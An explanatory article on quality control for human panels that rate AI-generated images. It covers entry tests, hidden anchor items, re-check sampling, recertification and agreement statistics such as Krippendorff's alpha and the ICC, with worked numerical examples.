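# Quality control for human rating panels that judge generated images: qualification tests, hidden anchor items, re-checks and recertification

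## How rating panels work and how their agreement is measured

A rating panel is a group of people who score or compare images under a common set of instructions. Developers of text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture, use panels to find out whether the pictures look real, whether they match the prompt and what is wrong with them. Software can estimate some of this, but its estimates do not always match people's judgments. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues compared four models. CogView2 ranked first on FID, a popular statistic that compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones, but human raters ranked it third for realism.

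Developers fall back on human scores, but raters disagree with one another, lose concentration and change their standards over time. Organisers try to control quality with entry tests, training, hidden items with known answers, re-checks of finished work and periodic retesting. Few people have tested these procedures on generated images, so much of the evidence comes from video quality tests, photo rating, exam marking and clinical trials.

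### One panel, from recruitment to recertification

An organiser can open the task to a crowd, meaning anyone who accepts it on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or appoint an expert panel, a fixed group of raters with relevant skill or training. *SIQA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used experts because it studied scientific figures, some of them AI-generated, and a figure can look good but show impossible chemistry. Its 17 raters were professionals in technical fields or students familiar with the scientific literature.

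Each rater then receives a rubric, a written guide to what earns each score, often with reference examples, which are images the rater can openly consult. Some organisers also have raters practise first. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a test of generated video, every rater completed 30 practice items, and the organisers went over the wrong and ambiguous answers before the actual rating began.

Candidates must then pass a qualification test before they can rate images. Each test item has a reference score that the organisers treat as correct, usually because senior raters agreed on it or because it is the average of many earlier ratings. Li and colleagues used 30 images with a consensus score from senior raters, and admitted only candidates whose scores had a Spearman rank correlation above 0.8 with that consensus. Rank correlation measures how closely two people agree on the order of the images.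 It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A test based only on order cannot detect severity, which is a steady tendency to score low. A candidate who scores every image one point below the senior raters has a perfect correlation and passes. Otani and colleagues tried a much shorter test of three simple questions, but a test that short lets some careless candidates pass by luck.

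(Li and colleagues call their entry test a calibration test. Calibration here means something else, a short set of items with reference scores that an already qualified rater works through before a session, to refresh and check the standard.)

The organiser hides checks among the ordinary images during rating. An anchor item, often called a gold or control item, has a reference score that the rater cannot see. A trap question tests only attention, for instance by telling the rater which answer to give. A repeated item is an image that the same rater scores again later, to check whether the two scores match. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) hid traps among chatbot answers that an in-house team was rating. Some traps had the words of each sentence in reverse order, some had up to a third of their characters missing, and some answered a different question. Raters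 who repeatedly failed to mark these down left the panel, and other team members redid their ratings.

Organisers also limit raters' workloads, since tired raters get careless. Li and colleagues kept sessions to about an hour, with at least half an hour's rest afterwards. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) limited its 15 specialists in photography and AI images to 30 images a day.

Once a rater finishes a batch, somebody else may re-check a sample of it. *MultiWorldBench* inspected a random 20% of each batch and had a different rater redo the whole batch if more than 10% of the inspected answers were wrong. For a batch of 100, that meant three or more errors among the 20 inspected answers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* had at least three other experts review every annotation. A re-check can also lead to a rater's scores being excluded. Five people scored edited images for *ReasonEdit* (2026),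 which kept only the scores of the four who passed both the initial calibration and the later quality check.

When raters disagree, the organiser may adjudicate, which means settling the rating through discussion or a senior rater's decision. Agreement figures are meaningful only if the organiser calculates them before adjudication, because adjudication itself makes the ratings agree.

An image's mean opinion score is the average of its raters' remaining scores. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated images that contain long texts, averages three ratings on each of four criteria and weights the criteria equally to produce an image's composite score. *TIQA* (2026), a study of the lettering inside generated images, gives each full image two mean opinion scores, one for its overall quality and one for its text. Averaging evens out random errors but doesn't correct an error that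 all the raters share.

Recertification means repeating the qualification test at intervals as a condition of staying on the panel. It is meant to catch drift, a change over time in how a rater or a whole panel applies the scale. Image panels rarely report using it. The nearest case is *Q-Mirror* (2025), for which 50 doctoral students rated machine-made pairs of science questions and pictures and attended periodic calibration sessions. Such sessions remind raters of the standard, but they don't remove raters who no longer meet it.

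### What raters judge and how they answer

Most panels rate images on some mixture of realism, match to the prompt, aesthetics and visible defects. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers and found that only 20 included human evaluation. In 18 of those, raters judged overall quality, and in 14 they judged relevance to the text.

Raters mix up the criteria unless the rubric separates them. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can draw things that require factual knowledge, such as a convex lens bringing parallel rays of light together. Under its rubric, the image-quality score drops only for visible flaws, such as blur or a distorted structure, and not for factual errors alone. A separate score for overall satisfaction may reflect both.

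Raters answer in one of three main forms. In the first, they score a single image on a five-point scale, ideally with a description for every point. Otani and colleagues' scale for prompt match runs from "Does not match at all" to "Matches exactly". In the second, they answer yes/no questions about a checklist of small statements. Yu and colleagues count an image in the stricter half of their benchmark as correct only if every required statement passes, so one rater error can change the result for the whole image. In the third, pairwise choice, they see two images for the same prompt and pick one. The raters for *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) chose "Image A", "Image B" or "Tie" on one criterion at a time, and had a checklist when the criterion was prompt match.

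Otani and colleagues consider comparisons easier for raters and more consistent than scores, but they chose scores. An image can win a comparison because it is good or because its opponent is bad, and a ranking against older models is of little use once people stop using those models. Scores, however, depend on each rater applying the same scale from one day to the next, which is why most quality control concerns scores.

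### Agreement, consistency, accuracy and validity

People who call a panel "reliable" may mean several things. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters give the same items the same scores. Intra-rater consistency is the extent to which one rater gives the same item the same score on two occasions, and organisers measure it by repeating items. Accuracy is how close scores are to a reference score. Organisers can measure it with a qualification test or anchor items. Validity is whether the scores mean what their users take them to mean.

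Raters can agree with one another and give consistent answers over time but still be wrong. Suppose three raters look at four images and say whether each shows a torii, the gate at the entrance of a Japanese shrine. All three believe that a torii is always red. But a torii may be bare stone or wood, as Yu and colleagues' checklist for such a prompt allows, and a Chinese-style archway is a failure whatever its colour. Two of the images show stone torii and two show red Chinese archways. Every rater rejects both torii and accepts both archways, and would do the same next week, so they agree on every image and are wrong about all four.

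If the senior raters who set the reference scores held the same belief about red gates, the three raters would also match the reference scores perfectly, but nobody could tell from the scores whether the model can draw a torii. Hidden items would not reveal the problem, because their "correct" answers would contain the same mistake. Only someone who knows about shrines could discover it. Yu and colleagues note that five raters agreed well on their reference labels, but that this agreement does not establish that every label is factually right.

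Accuracy can be poor in less contrived cases. In *TangPoetryBench* (2026), raters judged pictures generated from classical Chinese poems, including whether the poem's text had leaked into the picture. The organisers later checked every image by hand and found leaked text in 41. The raters had flagged 21 of these, about half, along with 12 images that had no leaked text.

### Alpha and the ICC, worked by hand

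The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of images to which the raters give the same score. It doesn't account for agreement by chance. If a panel scores nearly every image a 5, a rater who always answers 5 without looking at the images will still agree with the others nearly every time.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

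$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement among scores for the same image and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if the scores had nothing to do with the images. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0, and a panel that disagrees more than chance would get a negative value. For five-point scores, a common way to measure the disagreement between two scores is to square the difference. When every image has the same number of raters, $D_o$ is then the average squared difference over all pairs of scores within images, and $D_e$ is the average over all pairs in the whole pile, whichever images they came from.

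Here are three raters' scores for six images of very mixed quality, and next to them the same raters' scores for six good images.

| Image | Mixed set (raters 1, 2, 3) | Good set (raters 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2 | 4, 4, 5 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 |
| D | 4, 4, 3 | 5, 5, 4 |
| E | 5, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 4 |
| F | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |

In the mixed set, each image has three scores, which form three pairs, so the six images give 18 pairs. On images A, D and E, the third rater differs from the other two by one point, so each of those images has two pairs with a difference of 1. Six pairs therefore have a squared difference of 1 and the other twelve have 0, so $D_o$ = 6/18 = 0.333.

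$D_e$ is the mean squared difference across all pairs of the 18 pooled scores, which are two 1s, four 2s, four 3s, three 4s and five 5s. Of the 153 pairs, 26 match, 51 are one point apart, 40 are two apart, 26 are three apart and 10 are four apart. The pairs one point apart include, for example, the 2×4 = 8 pairs of a 1 and a 2. The squared differences add up to 51 + 4×40 + 9×26 + 16×10 = 605, so $D_e$ = 605/153 = 3.95, and alpha = 1 − 0.333/3.95 = 0.92.

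Percent agreement on the same scores is 50% if it counts only cases where all three raters match, and 67% if it counts matching pairs. Alpha also depends on how researchers measure disagreement, so it is hard to interpret if they don't report how they measured it. If the five scores were only labels, so that 4 against 5 was as bad as 1 against 5, the same table would give an alpha of 0.60. In Krippendorff's own worked example, alpha is 0.74 for labels and 0.85 for evenly spaced numbers.

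The intraclass correlation, or ICC, puts the question in terms of variance. *Meta-analytic pooling of intraclass correlation coefficient estimates* gives the basic formula, which for a rating panel reads

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between images}}{\text{variance between images} + \text{variance within images}}$$

The mixed set has a variance of about 2.05 between images and 0.17 within them, which makes the ICC 0.92, practically the same as alpha. The ICC has several versions. If one rater always scores a point lower than the rest, this reduces the absolute-agreement ICC but not the consistency ICC. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both. If the consistency ICC is higher, some raters are systematically more severe than others.

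### The same raters on better images

Social scientists commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8, and treat 0.667 to 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions. The three raters above pass easily on the mixed set. On the good set, they again agree on B, C and F, and the third rater again differs by one point on A, D and E. So $D_o$ is still 0.333, and percent agreement is still 50% or 67%. But the pooled ratings are now only seven 4s and eleven 5s. Of their 153 pairs, 77 differ, each by one point, so $D_e$ = 77/153 = 0.503. Alpha drops to 1 − 0.333/0.503 = 0.34, and the ICC drops to 0.37.

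The raters make the same one-point slips as before, but the images are now more alike, so those slips are about as large as the real differences between images. The low alpha correctly reflects that these scores are a poor guide to which of the six images is best, but it does not measure how careful the raters were.

In *Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk*, for example, Winther, Maschke and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to rate how completely a program had removed the bones from 180 medical scans. Of the 540 scores, 529 were "perfect", and all three radiologists agreed on 94.4% of the scans. Winther and colleagues did not report alpha, arguing that with so little expected disagreement, a few mismatches push it to about zero. Their published counts do give an alpha of about 0.07. They reported percent agreement instead, which can overstate reliability when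 nearly all scores are the same. Someone who scored every scan "perfect" without opening it would have matched the second radiologist on 173 of the 180.

The two measures can even rank criteria in opposite orders. On Spiliopoulou and colleagues' text panel, all three raters agreed about conciseness 88% of the time, with an alpha of 0.15, and about completeness only 67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.47. Accuracy has the same problem, because when nearly every answer deserves a high score, a rater can be accurate without noticing much about the answers. On a subset that more experienced raters had also scored, the panel was 95% accurate for conciseness, counting any score within the experienced raters' range as accurate, but the two teams' average scores had a correlation of only 0.12.

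Averaged over all six criteria, that panel was unanimous 81% of the time and had an alpha of 0.28. Yu and colleagues' five raters were unanimous on 83% of 288 pass/fail statements about generated images, and their alpha was 0.77. The gap in alpha is partly because unanimity is harder for five people than for three. About a fifth of Yu and colleagues' statements also failed by majority vote, so there were more differences between items for the raters to detect.

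For generated images the clearest warning comes from Otani and colleagues, who ran one protocol on three sets of prompts:

| Prompt set | Alpha, realism | Alpha, prompt match |
|---|---|---|
| COCO Captions | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| PartiPrompts | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| DrawBench | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Otani and colleagues suggest that DrawBench was harder to judge because of its long texts, rare words and misspellings. That may well be part of the reason, but only the COCO set included real photographs, which averaged 4.49 for realism, compared with 3.09 for the best model. Adding images that nearly everyone scores high widens the spread of scores and raises alpha, even if the raters are no better at judging the generated ones. The three alphas are not enough to separate these explanations.

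The ICC has the same property. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* points out that, for brain scans, either more precise measurement or a more varied sample can raise it. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review for radiologists, similarly warns that values of kappa, another chance-corrected measure, can't be compared reliably across studies. So if a company introduces a qualification test in March and alpha rises from 0.4 to 0.6 on a new collection of images, the change of images may explain the whole increase. A fair trial of a quality-control procedure has raters with and without the procedure judge the same images.

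### Fixed rubrics and personal opinions

Whether agreement is desirable depends on what the panel is for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one standard set by guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which they record their own opinions. In prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the organiser should find out which. In descriptive annotation, a disagreement may be an error or a real difference of opinion, and the scores alone do not show which.

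Röttger and colleagues tested the distinction on hate speech in text, not on images. They randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20, and all three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, so a change of material cannot explain the differences in agreement. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and had a kappa of 0.20 and a percent agreement of 74%. The second group received detailed guidelines and answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. Their kappa was 0.78 and their percent agreement 94%. The third group answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition, and their figures were 0.15 and 73%.

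The group with the short definition is the most relevant to image panels. Its members were asked a prescriptive question but answered like people giving their opinions. An organiser who asks for "realism, from 1 to 5" with a one-line explanation is probably collecting opinions too, whether or not they intend to.

A rating can be wrong only if a rubric defines the right answer. A rubric can settle whether a generated hand has five fingers, and most questions about whether an image matches its prompt. Beauty is mostly a matter of opinion, and realism falls somewhere in between. Qualification tests and anchor items are therefore well suited to tasks like counting fingers. If an organiser uses anchor items for beauty and removes everyone who misses them, agreement will rise because people with different tastes have been removed. This matters even more when experts and the public like different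 things. Trap questions still work on panels that rate beauty, because they test whether raters are paying attention. Repeated items also work to some extent, though a rater may legitimately change their mind.

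## What calculation says the checks can and cannot detect

Some limits of quality control can be calculated without running an experiment. For example, a ten-item entry test with a pass mark of eight admits more than a third of the candidates who get only 70% of such items right. Such calculations need only a very simple model of how a rater arrives at a score.

### A model of a single score

Write the score that rater *i* gives image *j* as

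$$x_{ij} = q_j + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q_j$ is the true quality of the image, $b_i$ is the rater's steady shift up or down, and $e_{ij}$ is a random error that changes from one rating to the next. A severe rater has a negative $b$.

The best evidence for this model comes from video. In *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment*, Janowski and Pinson (2015) had 28 people rate short clips on a five-point scale and showed some of the clips three or six times. Across this and eight other sets of video ratings, the raters' shifts had a standard deviation of 0.34 points, and 85% of raters were within about half a point of the average. Random error was a bigger problem. Even the most consistent of the 28 departed from their own usual score for a clip 18% of the time, and the least consistent did so half the time. The model is a simplification, since some clips were hard for everybody to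 score, such as one that cut between scenes of different quality, and six of the 28 raters changed their severity noticeably between sessions.

The checks detect different terms of the equation. With a repeated item, the organiser subtracts one score from the other, so quality and severity cancel and only random error remains. This check therefore misses a rater who consistently scores two points too low. With an anchor item, the organiser subtracts the reference score, which leaves severity plus random error. The average of these differences over many anchors estimates the rater's severity, and their scatter estimates the random error. A qualification test can do the same before the work starts, but if the organiser only marks each answer right or wrong, the result combines severity and random error. A trap question catches only raters whose random error is very large because they aren't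 looking. A re-check compares two people, so a gap between their scores may come from either of them.

All these estimates need many items. If a rater's random error has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, ten anchors give the rater's severity to within about 0.43 points (at 95% confidence), which is more than the severity of a typical rater. A hundred anchors give it to within 0.14. Random error is even harder to estimate. After ten repeated items, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.75 times the estimate. Janowski and Pinson therefore advise against screening raters by repeated items, since the usual proposals rely on only a few.

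### Correcting severity instead of excluding raters

If a rater consistently scores half a point low, the organiser can add half a point to each of their scores. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which publishes the standard methods for video quality tests, described a procedure for this in *P.913*. The organiser averages all the scores for each item, calculates each rater's average difference from those item averages, and subtracts that difference from all of the rater's scores. The ITU withdrew *P.913* in 2024 after moving its content into *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*.

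When every rater scores every image, subtracting each rater's shift changes no image's average, because each average already includes every rater's shift once. It only reduces the spread, which makes small differences easier to detect. Janowski and Pinson tried it on six sets of high-definition video ratings and compared every pair of clips within each set. Another 2.69% of pairs became statistically distinguishable, 0.08% stopped being so, and no pair changed order. This small gain required no extra ratings.

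Severity does more damage when raters divide up the work. Suppose three images all deserve a 4, each image gets two ratings, and rater 3 is one point more severe than the others:

| Image | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | – | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | – | 3 | 3.5 |
| C | – | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

Image A looks half a point better only because rater 3 never saw it. One round of the correction shrinks the gap only to 0.125, because rater 3's low scores also pull down the averages that the organiser compares them with. A second round, starting from the corrected averages, shrinks it to 0.03, and further rounds remove it. All three images then score 3.67 rather than 4, because the procedure assumes that the raters' shifts average out to zero. It can establish that rater 3 is a point more severe than the other two, but not who is right. Only reference scores from outside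 the panel can reveal whether the whole panel is too severe.

In *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020) repeat the rounds until the scores settle, and also weight each rater by consistency. A rater's weight is one divided by the square of their random error, so someone with an error of 1 point counts a quarter as much as someone with an error of 0.5. ITU (2023) has added this method, which it calls "soft rejection", to BT.500, its recommendation on judging television pictures.

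The older method in BT.500 removes raters. For each item, the organiser calculates the mean and standard deviation of the panel's scores and marks as outliers those at least two standard deviations from the mean (about 4.5 if the scores are far from a bell curve). The organiser removes a rater if more than 5% of their scores are outliers and the outliers are split fairly evenly between high and low. For example, a rater with five high outliers and three low ones in 100 ratings is removed, while a rater with one high and seven low stays, so the rule tends to keep raters who are merely severe.

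The BT.500 test also cannot exclude anyone on many image panels. With only five ratings per image, no score can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, however absurd it is, so the test never excludes a rater. ITU also restricts the test to panels of non-experts with relatively few raters, for example fewer than 20, and says to apply it only once per experiment.

Li, Bampis and colleagues found a case where the BT.500 rule failed on a larger panel. In a set of Netflix video ratings, a software fault had shuffled four people's scores among the clips. The rule caught three of them but missed the fourth, whose outliers were too lopsided. The weighting method estimated a very large random error for all four, so their scores had very little influence. Over 22 datasets, it fitted the scores better and gave narrower confidence intervals than plain averaging, BT.500 rejection, or severity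 removal followed by rejection. Most of the improvement often came from removing severity. On one dataset, the average interval was 0.59 points wide with plain averages, 0.60 after BT.500 rejection, 0.49 when severity was removed as well, and 0.46 with the weighting method.

Excluding raters leaves fewer scores to average, while correcting their scores does not. Janowski and Pinson describe an older video test that excluded 24 of its 114 raters based on eyesight tests and repeated items. Because the standard error depends on the square root of the number of raters, the spread of the remaining scores had to fall by at least 11% to keep the averages as precise. It didn't, so the averages were more precise with the 24 raters included.

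Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, handle severity on a different scale. They treat each score as a choice between neighbouring categories:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = q_j - s_i - t_k$$

Here $s_i$ is the rater's severity and $t_k$ is how hard it is to reach category $k$. Raising a rater's severity by 1 divides their odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 by about 2.7. The steps between categories need not be equal. A severe rater's shift in points shrinks near the ends of the scale because nobody can score below 1, an effect the simple additive model leaves out.

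Neither approach can tell a careless rater from a knowledgeable one who disagrees with the rest of the panel. If four raters believe that every torii is red and a fifth knows that some are not, the fifth will appear to have the largest random error, and consistency weighting will almost eliminate that rater's influence.

### How many weak candidates pass an entry test

Statistical correction deals with severity but does not make a rater's random errors any smaller. For that, organisers try to admit better raters.

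Suppose a candidate has a fixed probability $p$ of getting any test item right. The chance of passing a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

A candidate who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing a ten-question test that requires at least eight correct answers. This is the sum of the probabilities of getting exactly eight right (0.233), nine right (0.121) and ten right (0.028). *TIQA* used a test of this length and pass mark. The table compares it with longer tests that also require 80%.

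| Candidate is right | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 5% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% | 8% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% | 58% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

A ten-item test is enough to keep out most people who are guessing on yes/no questions, but not to separate mediocre candidates from good ones. Suppose 100 people apply, and half of them answer correctly 70% of the time and the other half 90%. The ten-item test admits about 19 of the weaker group and 46 of the stronger, so 29% of the new panel is weak. A 50-item test admits about 4 of the weaker group and 50 of the stronger, which reduces the weak share to 7%. A test of any length doesn't help much with candidates whose accuracy is right at the pass mark.

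Retakes undo much of this. A candidate who is right 70% of the time and gets three tries, each with new items, has a 76% chance of passing the ten-item test at least once. A candidate who is right 60% of the time has a 42% chance.

How well a qualification test detects guessing also depends on which answers count as right. On a five-point scale, someone who guesses at random matches the exact reference score a fifth of the time and has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting eight out of ten. If organisers accept any answer within one point of the reference, a candidate who answers 3 to everything is right whenever the reference is 2, 3 or 4. That candidate gets six and fails if the ten reference scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, but passes without looking at an image if eight of them are 2, 3 or 4.

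### One failed anchor or a running score

A qualification test measures only how a candidate rated on one day, when they knew they were being tested. Anchor items continue the check during the work, and the organiser has to decide how many failures to tolerate.

Removing a rater after a single failure sounds strict but sensible. Yet a very good rater, who is right on 95% of anchors, gets 20 in a row right with a probability of only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The other 64% of the time they fail at least one and are out. The alternative is to require a minimum accuracy, here 80%, over a reasonable number of anchors:

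| Rater is right | Removed for one failure in 20 | Removed for under 16 of 20 | Removed for under 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 64% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 88% | 4% | 0.9% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 76% | 92% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 95% | 99.8% |

The accuracy threshold is clearly better at keeping good raters, but its main drawback is delay. If one image in ten is an anchor, a rater has scored 200 images before the organiser has 20 results. Under the one-failure rule, a rater who is right 70% of the time lasts only about three anchors on average, or some 33 images. An organiser can recover some of that speed by pausing anyone who misses at least two of the first five anchors and reviewing their work. This pauses 2% of raters who are right 95% of the time and 47% of those who are right 70% of the time.

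A running threshold needs a minimum number of anchors before it takes effect. Otherwise one failure among the first four puts a rater at 75%, below the threshold, and this happens to 19% of the very good raters. Counting all anchors since the beginning, rather than only the latest ones, can also hide a decline. If a rater gets 95 of the first 100 right and then, through boredom, falls to 60%, their overall accuracy stays at or above 80% for about another 75 anchors, which is 750 images of poor work. Judging each new block of 20 separately would catch the decline much sooner, but it gives good raters more chances to fail through bad luck. Over ten blocks, a rater who is steadily right 90% of the time has a 36% chance of scoring below 16 out of 20 at least once. A failed block is therefore a better reason to review a rater's recent scores than to dismiss the rater.

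### Better raters or more raters

An organiser with a limited budget can spend it on finding better raters or on collecting more ratings per image. The Spearman-Brown formula puts the two on the same scale. Averaging $k$ ratings leaves the real differences between images as they are but divides the variance of the random error by $k$. If a single rater's scores have an ICC of $r$, the average of $k$ raters therefore has a reliability of

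$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If better selection raises the single-rater ICC from 0.37 to 0.50, the reliability of a five-rater average rises from 1.85/2.48 = 0.75 to 2.5/3 = 0.83. Reaching about the same reliability with the original raters would take eight people (0.82) or nine (0.84). On 1,000 images, better selection therefore saves 3,000 to 4,000 ratings, and it is worth paying for if it costs less than those ratings would.

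However, an increase from 0.37 to 0.50 is a lot to expect from an entry test. The error variance is 1.7 times the variance between images at 0.37 and equal to it at 0.50, so selecting raters with the test would have to remove about 41% of the error variance.

The benefit also shrinks as the panel grows. With 20 raters, the same change in ICC raises the reliability only from 0.92 to 0.95. *KonIQ-10k* (Hosu, Lin and colleagues, 2019) collected 120 crowd ratings for each of 10,073 photographs. With that many ratings, an ICC of 0.37 would give a reliability of 0.986, and an ICC of 0.50 would give 0.992. Noisy raters are therefore acceptable in a large crowd if their errors are random, but not in a panel with three or five ratings per image.

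A small panel can also have each member rate the same images several times. Janowski and Pinson found that three ratings from each of seven people tracked the full panel's averages about as well as one rating from each of 18. *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)* (Pérez, Janowski and colleagues, 2021) proposes having three or four team members rate everything repeatedly, as a quick way to analyse new technology or prepare for a full test. Repetition averages out each person's random error but not their severity or personal tastes, which do not cancel across so few people.

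### What a clean re-check rules out

Re-checks test the finished ratings directly. If the true error rate in a large batch is $p$, the chance of re-checking 50 ratings and finding no errors is $(1-p)^{50}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is 5.8%. So after 50 checks with no errors, the batch may still contain almost 6% errors, at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of ratings checked, so ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors. The limit is a little lower when the checks cover a large share of a small batch. After 50 checks with no errors in a batch of 100, the other 50 ratings could still contain up to four errors, or 4% of the batch.

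When the checker does find errors, the estimated error rate is probably less precise than most organisers expect. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculated the margins of error for a batch of 1,000 annotations in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. If the true error rate is 5%, checking 100 annotations gives a margin of plus or minus 4 percentage points, and checking 200 gives a margin of 2.75 points. They report that most annotation projects choose the number of checks without justification, and usually choose too few.

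But an organiser often doesn't need to know the error rate, only whether to accept the batch or send it back. Acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection that dates from the 1940s, answers this narrower question. The organiser chooses an acceptable error rate $p_a$ and an unacceptable one $p_r$, then looks for a sample size $n$ and a maximum number of errors $c$ such that

$$P(X \le c \mid p_a) \ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad P(X \le c \mid p_r) \le \beta$$

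where $X$ is the number of errors in the sample. The risk of rejecting a batch with the acceptable error rate is then at most $\alpha$, and the risk of accepting one with the unacceptable rate is at most $\beta$. Between the two rates is an indifference zone, in which either decision will do.

The re-check in *MultiWorldBench* is a plan of this kind. Inspectors check 20 answers from a batch of 100, and the batch passes if they find at most two errors. If they catch every error in their sample, a batch with 5 wrong answers passes 95% of the time, one with 10 passes 68%, one with 20 passes 18% and one with 30 passes 2%. The rule can therefore separate batches with about 5% errors from batches with 20% or more, but its 10% threshold doesn't guarantee that a passing batch has fewer than 10% errors.

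Finer distinctions take far more work. Klie and colleagues set up a strict plan to separate 1% from 3% errors, with an $\alpha$ of 1% and a $\beta$ of 10%, and a relaxed plan to separate 2% from 5%, with risks of 5% and 20%. They then ran 1,000 simulated inspections on each of two text datasets with known errors. CoNLL 2003, which marks names in sentences, has errors in 6.4% of its sentences, and IMDB, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, has 2.0% errors. The table gives the number of items to inspect:

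| Dataset and plan | Estimating the error rate | One fixed sample | One by one, with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL, strict | 803 to 1,389 | 585 | 92 |
| CoNLL, relaxed | 288 to 443 | 278 | 98 |
| IMDB, strict | 992 to 1,993 | 682 | 462 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 260 to 501 | 305 | 155 |

The sample sizes for estimating the error rate are ranges because they depend on the rate the organiser expects. In the last column, the inspector checks items one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough in either direction, or at a fixed maximum, so the numbers there are averages.

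Checking items one by one saves the most work when a batch is plainly bad. CoNLL's error rate is above both rejection limits, so the inspector could usually stop after fewer than 100 sentences. IMDB's 2% error rate falls in the strict plan's indifference zone, where evidence builds up most slowly and the simulated decisions went both ways. Without the cap, the relaxed plan needed 620 items on IMDB, twice as many as a fixed sample. Klie and colleagues say the method can generally save up to half the checks needed to estimate the error rate at the same level of confidence. They haven't tried it in a live annotation project.

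Even the relaxed plan requires a lot of re-checking for most image panels. About 300 re-checks are practical on a batch of 10,000 ratings but not on a batch of 500. Smaller panels will have to settle for catching bad batches or combine several raters' work into one batch. If they combine it, they can't tell from an acceptance whether one rater was much worse than the rest.

### Wrong reference scores, easy items and shared errors

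These calculations all assume that the reference scores are correct, that the checked items resemble the ordinary ones, and that errors are independent. Real panels violate all three, and some of the consequences are large.

If 5% of the reference scores are wrong, a perfect rater looks like one who is right 95% of the time. A set of 20 anchors then has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong reference score, and under the one-failure rule that score would remove every rater who judged the item correctly. Many failures on the same anchor are a reason to examine the anchor before the raters. Re-checks can make raters look better than they are, because checkers miss errors. If a checker notices only 70% of errors, 50 clean checks rule out error rates above 8.3%, not 5.8%.

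Anchors also tend to be too easy, because organisers like to pick images on which senior raters agreed, and people agree most readily on obvious cases. Suppose a rater is right on 95% of easy images and 60% of hard ones, and half of the ordinary images are hard. The rater's accuracy on ordinary images is 77.5%, but if all the anchors are easy, it will look like 95%.

Errors often come in clusters. If a rater misreads one image, they may answer several checklist questions about it wrongly, so 50 re-checked answers from five images carry much less information than 50 answers from 50 images. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors on the same image, the five-image sample is about as informative as 14 independent answers, and finding no errors in it would rule out only error rates above roughly 20%. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend sampling whole images rather than individual labels within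 them. Errors also cluster when raters are tired, so a sample from the first half hour of a session is a poor guide to the last half hour.

Errors that several raters share are the most misleading case. Suppose the raters' error variance equals the variance between images, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because they all overlook the same kind of distorted hand. The shared errors make their scores agree more, so the single-rater ICC is 0.6 even though only half of the variance in scores reflects true quality. For five raters, the Spearman-Brown formula then predicts a reliability of 0.88, but true quality accounts for only 0.74 of the variance in their average score. Adding more raters of the same kind could never raise this share above 0.83.

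## Experiments on who is admitted to the panel

A calculated pass rate is reliable only if the organiser knows how accurate the candidates are and the test measures what the job requires. Neither is safe to assume with a crowd of strangers, so somebody has to try the entry test and compare the results. Otani and colleagues did this with generated images, while the other experiments used photographs and video.

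### Four ways to filter a crowd

Otani and colleagues used 200 pictures with captions. Half were real photographs from COCO Captions, a collection of everyday scenes with one-sentence descriptions written by people. Stable Diffusion, an image generation model from 2022, produced the other half from such captions. Three raters scored each picture for realism and for how well it matched its caption. Raters earned $0.04 per picture and could score at most 40 pictures each.

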